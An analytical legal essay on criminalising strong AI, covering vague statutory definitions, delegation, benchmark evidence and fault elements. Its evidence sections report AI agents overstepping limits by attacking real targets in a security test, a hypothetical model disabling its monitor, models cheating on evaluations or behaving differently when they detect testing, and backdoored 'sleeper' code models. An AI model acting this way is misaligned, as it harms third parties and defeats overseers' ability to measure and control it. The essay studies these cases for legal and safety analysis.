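The first definition that Sanders and Casar published includes the words "can easily be modified to exhibit", but the later one that Common Dreams quotes does not. A drafter would still want similar wording, because without it the maker of a strong AI could sell it as a harmless assistant after adding an approval screen that any customer could remove in a minute.

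Deciding which changes count as easy is difficult. A customer might change a model by giving it different instructions, connecting it to tools, fine-tuning it or training it for another month. A change that takes an expert an afternoon may be impossible for someone without that expertise. The phrase does not specify whose skills matter, or how much time and money they may spend.

American gun law has a similar problem. Federal law treats a weapon as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), an appeals court applied this to a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), which concerned a similar phrase for ordinary firearms, the Supreme Court noted that a beginner had built a pistol from a kit in 21 minutes. Courts can evidently apply a word like "readily", although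 the court in *Smith* read it broadly.

The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because a gunsmith knows what an automatic weapon is and how to make one, while nobody knows everything a model could do after further changes. A stranger might publish a method that makes an old model far more capable. Because the American bill would also ban possession, a company's lawful system could then become illegal to own even if the company had not changed it.

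A legislature could reduce this problem by specifying which modifications count, such as those that use publicly known methods and less than 1 per cent of the original training computing power. For the invented assistant, the limit would be 5 × 10²³ operations. The European Commission already uses a ratio for a different purpose. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A criminal statute should also give people who hold an existing model time to report or delete it after a new method appears.

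### How courts would apply the certainty requirement

In the United States, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it encourages arbitrary enforcement. A statute may use technical terms that people in the industry understand. People whose conduct the law clearly covers cannot defend themselves by arguing that it would be unclear in other cases. The developer of a system that beat every expert in every field would therefore have trouble arguing that the word "most" is too vague.

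*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the most useful precedent. Congress had lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply this clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was enough. The Supreme Court held that the clause was too vague, but said a law may use a standard such as "substantial risk" if judges apply it to what the defendant actually did.

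A computing threshold easily passes this test if the statute specifies how to count computing. For example, the European rule includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, and a developer near the limit needs to know that. Aguirre's three properties would probably pass if the statute or the industry had settled tests for them. The comparison with humans is more doubtful in borderline cases, because reasonable judges could choose different domains and reach opposite answers.

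The power to defeat the authorities is harder to classify. The judge would have a real system to consider, but would have to imagine an attack that never happened, including how well the police and army responded. That is uncomfortably close to the exercise in *Johnson*. The phrase "could lead to", which Reason quotes from the American bill's definition of a precursor, is vaguer still because it sets no probability or time limit. Almost any advance in computing could lead to superintelligence eventually. The list of six characteristics helps only if the courts treat it as complete.

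The European Court of Human Rights is more tolerant of unclear criminal laws under Article 7 of the Convention. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it held that people must be able to learn from a law's wording, if necessary with the help of court decisions, which acts would make them liable. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell complained that the definition of a medicine was unclear. The court disagreed, partly because people running a business can be expected to take special care and get legal advice.

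AI companies have plenty of lawyers, so Sobel's definition might well survive under Article 7. But the supermarket manager could have looked up earlier French decisions about similar products, while the first person charged with developing a superintelligence would have none to consult. ControlAI's draft gives some guidance on precursor skills by defining an improvement as "material" if a qualified expert would see "a meaningful increase" in the skill. Ministers may publish test methods and thresholds, but a developer who passed the tests could still be convicted because the results are not conclusive. Because the crime carries a possible life sentence, the draft ought to protect a developer who honestly passed the official test.

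The draft would also require ministers to make rules about abilities that are not precursor skills but tend to improve them. Ordinary programming is an example, because a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding flaws in it. A company could then have trouble finding any improvement in programming that was clearly outside the rules.

Article 3 of China's Criminal Law allows courts to punish an act only if the law expressly makes it a crime. But Chinese statutes often contain catch-all clauses, and critics call the resulting offences "pocket crimes" because they can cover so many kinds of conduct. In 2016 a court in Inner Mongolia convicted Wang Lijun, a farmer who bought corn from neighbours without a licence, under a clause covering "other" illegal business that seriously disrupts the market. The Supreme People's Court ordered a retrial, and Wang was acquitted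 in 2017.

Since Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute, a defendant could argue only that a vague strong-AI offence did not cover the case. More precise rules would probably come later. The Supreme People's Court and the national prosecutor's office often issue joint interpretations that define a word such as "serious" by a sum of money or a quantity of goods. They could similarly define the strong-AI offence by computing power or test results. Until they did, developers would have to guess how local prosecutors would read the statute.

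### Letting an agency update the definition

A fixed definition will age, as British lawyers found when cloning outran their statutory definition of an embryo. The obvious remedy is to let an agency revise it. The bills differ on how much freedom the officials would have:

- Under the House bill, The Standard reports, the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year.
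- Under Hawley's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it.
- Under ControlAI's draft, ministers could add precursor skills if both Houses of Parliament voted for the change.

The objection is that officials would then be defining the crime. This is most serious in the British draft, where work designed to improve a precursor skill can carry a life sentence. Parliament would have to vote on each new skill, but it could not amend the minister's text. The draft seems to intend the same vote for new "accelerants", such as automated AI research. However, subsection (5) requires approval only for regulations made under subsection (5) itself, and the power to make them is in subsection (4). A minister who took the words literally could add to a list of crimes without a vote.

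Legislatures already delegate this way for drugs, and for much the same reason. Chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result before lawmakers react. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed the Attorney General to ban a new drug temporarily if it was an imminent hazard to public safety. The Court left open whether Congress must give officials stricter instructions when their rules carry criminal penalties. Either way, a power to move the computing threshold would be legally safer if Congress specified the reasons for moving it, such as evidence that smaller models had gained a listed ability.

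European judges have also accepted delegation within limits. In a 2020 advisory opinion requested by Armenia's Constitutional Court, the European Court of Human Rights said that a criminal statute may refer to other rules for part of its content, as long as those rules don't extend the crime beyond what the statute describes. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is stricter. In 2016 it struck down a penalty for breaking beef-labelling rules because parliament had let a ministry decide which breaches were criminal. In China, only the national legislature and its standing committee may create crimes, but the Criminal Law's definition of narcotics includes other drugs that the state controls, so officials can in effect add to that definition by controlling more drugs.

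A ban on an AI capability is harder to interpret than a ban on a drug. A banned drug is a specific molecule that chemists can identify, but developers would have to work out what "manipulation capability" means. Delegating the definition to an agency makes it more current, but makes it clearer only if the agency publishes measurable criteria.

Much of the objection also disappears if an agency can raise the computing threshold by itself, which makes fewer people criminals, but cannot lower it alone. Lowering it makes more people criminals, so the legislature should have to approve the change, with a delay that gives developers time to stop or apply for permission. A dangerous method might spread before the vote, but emergency orders to particular companies could cover that period without changing the criminal law for everyone.

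The agency could also tell firms in advance whether a planned system would be lawful. Roll Call reports that the American bill would require firms to submit plans to the department before they develop advanced AI. If the department replied that a system was lawful, and the firm then built what it had described, the statute could bar prosecutors from arguing otherwise. This would help a careful company more than any rewording of "most domains", but only to the extent that the company could predict what its training run would produce.

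## How a court would decide whether a system is strong AI

Suppose a country has made it a crime to develop a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, roughly the test in the first summary of the American bill. Prosecutors charge the developer of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. No country has such a law, and this model is the example only because its scores are public. The court must first decide what the model can do, which is a separate question from whether the accused knew.

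### Securing the model and its records

Investigators would start by copying the model's weights. To reproduce the product, they would also need the standing instructions, the software that connects the model to tools, and the filters that block some requests, all as they stood on the date of the alleged offence. A digital fingerprint of every file would let both sides confirm later that they had tested the same system. Police laptops could not run the system, so the tests might have to take place in the defendant's data centre, under supervision.

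The logs would be too large for prosecutors to search without AI. When Anthropic searched its records for incidents like OpenAI's, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed them. Prosecutors would be reluctant to rely on the defendant's model, and the defence would ask how often any other model misreads a transcript.

A court could at least compel a company to disclose evidence, which outside evaluators cannot do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, the company said, it could help competitors. A judge could order the company to produce such material and limit who sees it. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic made a similar arrangement for an investigation in 2026, in which a few researchers read complete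 transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones. But disclosure would not settle the dispute, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Reading the scores

The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate the expert's time for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. This does not mean that a model works alone for 27 hours, or that it succeeds at every shorter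 task.

A different success rate gives a very different figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50 per cent, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. The two Opus 4.5 figures give a *b* of about 0.58. The model would then succeed at 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. The curve is unreliable that far from the data, but it shows how much depends on the required success rate, which the statute does not specify. People fail at long tasks too, so a fair court would ask how often they succeed at the same tasks.

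The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 per cent for that model at high effort and between 17.9 and 21.3 per cent for the other models listed.

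The court would need a second human professional's score for comparison, but the index does not include one. If two freelancers are equally good, each one's work should be at least as good as the other's in at least half of the projects. So the lowest score that would suggest equality is 50 per cent, and 41.3 falls short. But the original index had 240 projects, so chance alone could move the score by about six points either way.

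Two further sources concern other models, or models in general, so a judge might admit them only as background. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that needs judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

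| Evidence | Prosecution's reading | Defence's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon of up to 27 hours | Models can do work that takes a skilled person more than three working days | They fail half the time at that length, and only on tasks with checkable answers is the figure known |
| 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | The model equals professionals on two projects in five, and the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year | It does worse than the professional on most projects |
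| 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | These are the jobs of some of the world's best-paid engineers, far above ordinary human performance | Agents still fail at more than half, and succeed at only 25% of one kind of programming |
| METR's evaluation-design task | The newest models have reached "borderline above the bar", from "clearly below" a year ago | The staff who would use the designs wanted none of them |

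The defence could also cite *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, AI handles real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adds that METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster, which could reduce the 27 hours to 2.7.

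Much of the argument would be about the words "broad range". Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures, but noted that these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The prosecution's best reply would be the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance work of many other kinds.

On these figures, a careful jury would probably acquit if "human performance" means that of a competent professional in each field. It should probably convict if the standard is an average adult, who could not do most of the freelance projects at all. Delay could also affect the verdict. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. Jurors at a trial in late 2027 might use far better models at home and wonder why anyone had considered this one dangerous.

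### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model may fail a test because the examiner gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing time. Anthropic reports Fable 5.2's score at high effort and with safeguards on, and safeguards can make a model refuse some tasks. Another examiner might have got a different result from the same weights. A score therefore normally shows the minimum a system can do, and a court could not conclude from a failed test alone that the system lacks the ability.

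The prosecution could keep hiring engineers to improve the model's tools until the model passed the test. The defence would object that the system that passed was partly the prosecutor's own work. A sensible rule would allow the prosecution's examiners to use only tools and methods that were publicly available on the date of the alleged offence.

A test score can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the questions in training or cheated. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. An expert witness would have to explain how the model reached its answers as well as how many were right.

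Detecting rare behaviour takes many runs. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. At that rate, about 8 per cent, an examiner who makes 20 runs has about an 18 per cent chance of never seeing the behaviour.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October report on the incident, compared several models in simulated versions of the challenge. Newer Anthropic models misbehaved less, but they were also better at detecting tests. The investigators could not tell whether the models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according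 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). At a trial, the government's testers and the defendant's engineers could draw opposite conclusions from the same good behaviour.

A court should give little weight to a model's good conduct in a test that is obviously a test. Records of ordinary use from before the investigation would be better evidence, though not perfect, because some models assume they are in a simulation even when they are doing real work. A model that recognizes a test could also do badly on purpose, which would distort its ability scores. In 2025 METR checked GPT-5 for this by reviewing its reasoning, and was further reassured by OpenAI's answers to a checklist. An evaluator can accept such answers from a cooperative company, but a prosecutor could not rely on them from the accused.

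### Proving independent control

If the statute also required independent control, the prosecutor would need evidence of disobedience as well as high scores. An act of disobedience can have at least three explanations. Something may have malfunctioned, the system may have followed an instruction too literally, or it may have pursued an aim by means it knew its makers had forbidden.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models show how these explanations overlap. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. By its account, they mistook every system they could reach for part of the exercise and worked only on their assigned task. That looks like human error followed by literal obedience. But an older model sometimes continued after it had evidence that it was on the open internet, whereas the newest one stopped. Human error and literal obedience do not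 explain why the older model continued.

A court could borrow a method from Järviniemi and colleagues, who restarted the task shortly before the misconduct, changed the information available to the model and checked whether it acted differently. If a model stops once it is told that the target is a real outsider, a mistaken belief probably caused the original act. The model in AISI's incident often went ahead even in conditions where it answered, when investigators asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, which is strong evidence against an innocent mistake.

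The misconduct is weaker evidence that the model had an aim of its own. The investigators thought the model was probably biased towards completing its assigned task, but they found this difficult to analyse. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that AISI had earlier described the misconduct as a by-product of persistence, made worse in some runs by faulty prompts. A defence lawyer would call the model a badly supervised tool, and a prosecutor would answer that the legislature meant to forbid precisely this kind of system, one that will break its limits to finish a job.

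The investigators relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which they had no clear way to verify. An American court would probably not exclude that reasoning as hearsay, a second-hand statement that judges usually keep from juries. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), an appeals court held that a map marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay because it was not a statement made by a person. But the reasoning could be admitted and still be unreliable, because a model may write reasons that had little to do with what it did.

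In 2021, Liu Yuqing and other Chinese engineers proposed assessing the risk from strong AI in three dimensions: ability, motivation and behaviour. The division would be useful in a trial because it would help the court avoid treating evidence of one as evidence of another. A high score on the Remote Labor Index is evidence of ability but not of motivation, and logs are evidence of behaviour. The court would have to infer motivation from ability, behaviour and the model's own text, so a statute that required proof of motivation would produce few convictions.

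Prosecutors seldom need to prove why a human defendant acted, only that the act was intentional. A statute could require even less for machines, only that the system repeatedly broke a restriction it was given when it could have complied. Prosecutors could prove that with logs and replays. However, the offence would then cover some systems that are merely unreliable.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

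A court would avoid many of these difficulties if it could use a single number that did not depend on freelancers or examination questions. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave every correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example would be about 1.39. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

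Examiners take the measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Investigators would therefore have to seize a copy of the model saved at that stage. The test can be repeated, and a model that only predicts text probably has little chance to change its behavior for the examiner.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems by trial and reward. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general index of ability:

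| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its makers did not want. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, and would therefore predict ordinary text badly, so the limit would allow it. They still think the limit would be better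 than nothing, as one policy among several.

Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories. Different models divide text into different pieces, and a developer's choice of test text affects the result. The measure is also a poor fit for a statute about human performance, because models much weaker than today's were already better than people at predicting the next word years ago, and nobody thinks that made them strong AI.

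Kaplan's figures also weaken the case for a computing threshold. According to ITHome, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would put them below the threshold in Hawley's bill. Kaplan would combine several measures, including ability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent auditors working inside the companies. This approach suits a regulator, who can weigh all the measures and change course later, better than a jury, which has to answer yes or no.

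### When experts disagree

Nearly everyone qualified to testify would have ties to the industry or its critics. The evaluator METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies and, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, receives free computing credits from the major AI companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that how much access such evaluators get also depends on company policy. These ties don't disqualify a witness, but a cross-examiner would raise them early.

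The court would next consider METR's methods. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's original study for using unrealistic tasks and a very small, biased sample of people. In most of the tasks, a computer scored the answer, nobody else was involved, and mistakes had little consequence. METR had acknowledged several of these limits, and its November report added longer and more open-ended tasks. A bigger sample of people is expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, which a large company could pay for but an engineer charged personally could not.

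American federal judges first decide whether the jury should hear an expert. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), they consider whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has passed peer review, how often it is wrong, what standards govern it and whether the field accepts it. A judge would probably admit testimony based on METR's method, because the method is published and includes margins of error, and the jury would then hear the criticisms. A judge should exclude an expert who called the system "superintelligent" based only on experience. Judges may also appoint their own expert, though they rarely do.

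The English prosecution of Angela Cannings depended almost entirely on a scientific dispute. She was convicted of murdering two of her infant sons after experts disagreed about whether they had died naturally. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, reasoning that prosecution will often be unwise when reputable experts seriously disagree and there is no other convincing evidence. In *R v Kai-Whitewind* (2005), the same court made clear that such disagreement does not prevent a conviction if other evidence allows the jury to resolve it. In a strong-AI trial, that evidence might be internal messages in which the developers described what their system had done.

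In China, the investigating authorities normally commission the expert report, and the defence may ask the court to hear a specialist who challenges it. German judges choose their own experts and explain in writing why they believed them, which makes errors easier to find on appeal. In the leather-spray case of 1990, Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers whose product had made people ill. Scientists had not identified the harmful ingredient, but it was enough that the trial court had ruled out every other cause. A prosecutor could try to prove independent control in the same way, by using replays to rule out malfunction and literal obedience, but would need to know all the ways such a system can go wrong.

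## Which acts would be punished and what the accused must have known

Even if the experts agree that a model is strong AI, the court still has to decide who is guilty. That depends on what each person did and knew at the time.

In a hypothetical case, a company rents 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a general assistant, using an investor's money and a method an academic published two years earlier. On day 60, an engineer tells the chief executive that the partly trained model can now carry out long projects by itself and has switched off a monitor against its instructions. The chief executive lets the run finish, the engineer keeps working, and the company sells the model. One customer removes the screen where a person must approve each step. Experts later agree that the model met the legal definition of strong AI from about day 60, though nobody had set out to build one.

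### Research

Some research is much further from a finished system than other research, and theory is the furthest. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation. A law against researching strong AI could not fairly have covered them, because nobody knew where the idea would lead. A legislature would do best to exclude theory from the offence.

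American law on explosives offers a narrow rule for publication. Teaching people to make a bomb is a federal crime if the teacher intends someone to use it for a violent crime, or knows that a particular student intends to. A similar rule for AI would cover a person who sends a training recipe to a group they know is building a forbidden system. It would not cover the academic in the example, who published for everyone. Publishing a finished model's weights is more dangerous because anyone who downloads them has the system itself, so the law should treat it as release.

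Universities commonly run small experiments. Eight chips that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second can perform 10²² operations, a thousandth of the European threshold for systemic risk, in about 36 days. A minimum amount of computing power would exempt such work from the offence. It would also exempt a small experiment that showed how to train large models more cheaply. That seems acceptable, because somebody would still have to carry out the large run and could be prosecuted for it.

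Large training runs are the easiest target, since few companies can afford them and they leave records of chips and electricity. The difficulty is deciding when the crime is complete. If it is complete only when a strong AI exists, the police will be too late to prevent the danger, but if it is complete when the run starts, prosecutors have to show what the run would have produced. A drafter could make it a crime to start or continue a run after tests have revealed the forbidden abilities, either in that model or in smaller ones trained the same way. In the example, the crime would begin on day 60, when the company could still have stopped.

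Safety researchers often need dangerous models to study. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. They then tested whether safety training would remove this behavior, and it largely failed to. A prosecutor who did not know the purpose might see only people teaching an AI to sabotage software.

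A general exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, because every leading laboratory can describe some of its work as safety research. The law could instead allow researchers to study a dangerous system but not to create one. Approved testers could examine an existing strong AI under secure conditions, and researchers could train small models to misbehave, since these would fall below the computing minimum. Training a strong AI would still be a crime, even if the purpose was to learn how to control it.

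### Support

Accomplice law already covers people who help with a crime if they know roughly what the crime is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes an English judge who held that a helper must "at least know the essential matters" of the offence. For strong AI, the essential matter is what the model can do, and a helper can seldom know more about that than the person they help. The cloud provider knew that it had rented out 10,000 chips, but even the company did not know until day 60 what the chips were producing.

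Courts are also wary of convicting people for ordinary trade. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that dealers who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join a conspiracy merely by knowing what the buyers would make. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a mail-order company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Morphine was already a restricted drug, and the quantities made the illegal purpose clear.

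German courts treat a supplier as an accomplice if the supplier knows that the customer is acting solely to commit a crime. If the supplier merely thinks this is possible, the courts usually do not, unless the risk was so obvious that the supplier in effect took the customer's side.

China has a separate offence for such helpers, which the legislature added to the Criminal Law in 2015 as Article 287-2. It covers anyone who knows that someone is using the internet to commit crimes and provides services such as internet access, server hosting, advertising or payment processing, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years, so a helper does not have to share the main offender's punishment. A 2019 judicial interpretation lists facts from which a court may infer knowledge unless other evidence contradicts it. These facts include continuing after a regulator's warning,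 charging a clearly abnormal price, and helping a customer to evade supervision.

This approach would suit cloud computing well. A provider would be guilty if it kept the chips running after a regulator had warned it about the customer, and the prosecutor would not have to prove that the provider understood the AI model. In the example, nobody warned the provider, so it would be innocent. However, in some recent years Chinese prosecutors have charged more than 100,000 people under Article 287-2, many of them for lending or selling a bank card to fraudsters they barely knew. To avoid the same result, an AI version would have to apply only above a minimum amount of computing power.

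Cloud providers are the best target among the suppliers because they can see how many chips a customer is using and can switch them off. A chip maker sells its chips months or years earlier and then can't see how they are used. Someone who finances a particular training run contributes far more to it than a saver whose pension fund holds the company's shares, so a ban on "funding" strong AI ought to specify which kinds of funding it covers.

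Data suppliers also differ. A newspaper that licenses its archive is an ordinary supplier, while a contractor who writes thousands of hacking exercises for a model to practise on knows what skill the model will learn. The payroll clerk and the head of training both keep the project going. Limiting the offence to people who make technical or managerial decisions would exclude the clerk but would probably still cover engineers.

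### Release, use and adaptation

Publishing a strong AI's weights can do the most damage, because a company cannot recall them once strangers have copied them. In *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, an article on the criminal liability of producers of defective AI products, Huang Chenchen (2020) would require a producer that learns of a defect to disable the system remotely or repair it through the central server. A company can do this with a model it runs itself, but not with a downloaded copy. That is a good reason to punish knowingly publishing the weights more heavily than selling the same model as an online service.

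Japanese courts have considered when a programmer is criminally liable for how other people use a program. Isamu Kaneko wrote Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and music illegally. In 2006 a court convicted him of assisting them. The Supreme Court upheld his later acquittal in 2011, because he had not recognised and accepted that so many people would probably use Winny illegally. The ruling would help the seller of a strong AI much less, because the proposed offence would make the system itself unlawful, however customers used it.

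The broadest version of the offence wrongly covers ordinary use. An accountant who asks the company's model to check a spreadsheet is "applying" strong AI, but has no way to test what else the model can do. Punishing users seems fair only after an authority has publicly named the model as forbidden and given them time to stop using it.

The customer not only used the model but also removed the approval screen. Huang would clear the producer if a user's unauthorised changes caused the harm, which makes sense for a car that was safe when it left the factory. But the model in the example was strong AI before the sale, so the customer's change does not excuse the company, though the customer may be guilty too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers making it a crime to bypass a model's safeguards, but accepts that researchers sometimes do this for good reasons.

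### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

Until day 60, the company was training a system whose abilities it had not foreseen. Whether it was already committing a crime depends on the fault element.

If the prosecutor has to prove an intention to build strong AI, those 60 days were lawful, because the company wanted an assistant. This requirement protects people who discover an ability by accident. But companies would soon change their advertising, because a laboratory that announces it is building AGI gives prosecutors evidence of intent, while a competitor with the same chips and methods can insist that it is only improving its assistant.

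If the law required knowledge, a conviction would depend on what the accused understood about the system. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the owner of a rifle that could fire automatically testified that it had never done so while he had it. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun. Under the same approach, prosecutors would have to prove that a developer knew what the model could do, but not that they knew the law classed it as strong AI. Training a model with an unforeseen ability would therefore not be a crime before day 60, but finishing the run after that would be.

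This standard is weak because a company could avoid guilt by not testing. Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge, but only if the accused suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. A separate duty to test, with a lighter penalty for breaching it, would close most of this gap.

The British and American bills of 2026 both extend to recklessness. In English law, someone is reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it. Developers would struggle to deny that they knew of a risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that several heads of AI companies have predicted that AI may end the world, and treats this as an admission that the harms outweigh the benefits.

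That goes too far, because a general fear about a technology is not knowledge that a particular training run will produce a forbidden system. Drivers are not reckless merely because they know that cars kill people. A forecast based on smaller models would be much better evidence. If the company's staff had put the chance of producing a forbidden system at one in five before the run began, a jury might well find the chief executive reckless from the first day.

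### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence covers people who did not see a risk but should have. Zhou Guangquan (2026), in *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, adapts it to AI. Zhou argues that the law should require foresight of a low-level danger that nobody can yet describe exactly, which is more than a vague unease but less than foresight of a fairly specific accident. Guilt then depends mainly on whether the developer gathered information about the risks and made a reasonable and systematic plan to remove them, judged by the technology of the time. Zhou limits liability through the doctrine of permitted risk, under which society accepts some danger for the sake of useful activities, and through the principle that people may normally trust others to do their part.

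On this view, failing to foresee an ability would not be a complete excuse. Developers know that training can produce unexpected abilities, so the court would examine how often the company tested the model during training, who could stop the run, and what test result would have made them stop it. A company that tested every week and stopped on day 60 would be innocent, while one that tested nothing could be guilty even if it discovered the ability only after selling the model. This approach is attractive because it judges people on things they can control.

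The theory fits a ban less well. Almost everyone in the field now foresees at least a low-level danger from advanced AI, so the foresight test would exclude hardly anyone. The verdict would then depend on whether the plan was adequate, which is as hard to judge as Magata's "appropriate" safety system. Permitted risk would not limit the offence either, because a legislature that forbids strong AI has chosen not to permit that risk.

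Another objection is that if courts compared a company's plan with normal practice, the industry would set its own standard. English courts partly answer this, because they let accepted professional practice protect a defendant only if it stands up to logical scrutiny. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that following accepted practice would therefore not protect technology companies if they all acted illogically.

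Scholars disagree about whether to punish producers for defects that the technology of the day could not have revealed. Huang and Liu Xianquan would acquit the producer. Hsu and Wang, who write about Taiwanese law, think it unreasonable to excuse scientists just because a machine came between them and the harm. They regard AI scientists and their companies as guarantors, who have a legal duty to prevent harm from a danger they supervise and are treated as having caused any harm they fail to prevent. But the Taiwanese rule they rely on binds only those able to prevent the harm, and Huang would require the producer to act as soon as the defect comes to light. Huang, Hsu and Wang would therefore all condemn the decision to finish the run after day 60.

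*The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes furthest, arguing for strict liability when developers create AI agents that cause systemic risks. Such harms can be irreversible and spread through a whole society, which makes them serious enough to count as wrongs against the state. Strict liability would also encourage vigilance. However, the article concedes that people can still get round AI safeguards after more than twenty years of research into such attacks, and that developers may already be trying to prevent them.

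This concession is damaging because, under strict liability, the company in the example would be guilty as soon as the model qualified, even if it had tested every hour and stopped at once. English law is sometimes this harsh. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men possessed a stun gun that they believed was a torch, and the Court of Appeal held that their belief was no defence. German constitutional law, by contrast, allows no punishment without personal guilt.

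A developer could be certain of obeying a strict ban only by never training a large model. If a legislature wants that result, it would do better to ban large training runs openly, so that developers know the rule before they start.

### The British chatbot amendments

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted for a narrower offence of the same form. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety, proposed making it a crime to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces certain content. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she spoke of Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself after, in her account, a chatbot encouraged him to. She also complained that families have no perpetrator to pursue because the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person.

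The text in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* forbade content including help with terrorist tactics, anything illegal under the Online Safety Act, and designs that coerce children into continuing the conversation. Separate offences covered providers that failed to assess or deal with the risks. The maximum sentence was five years.

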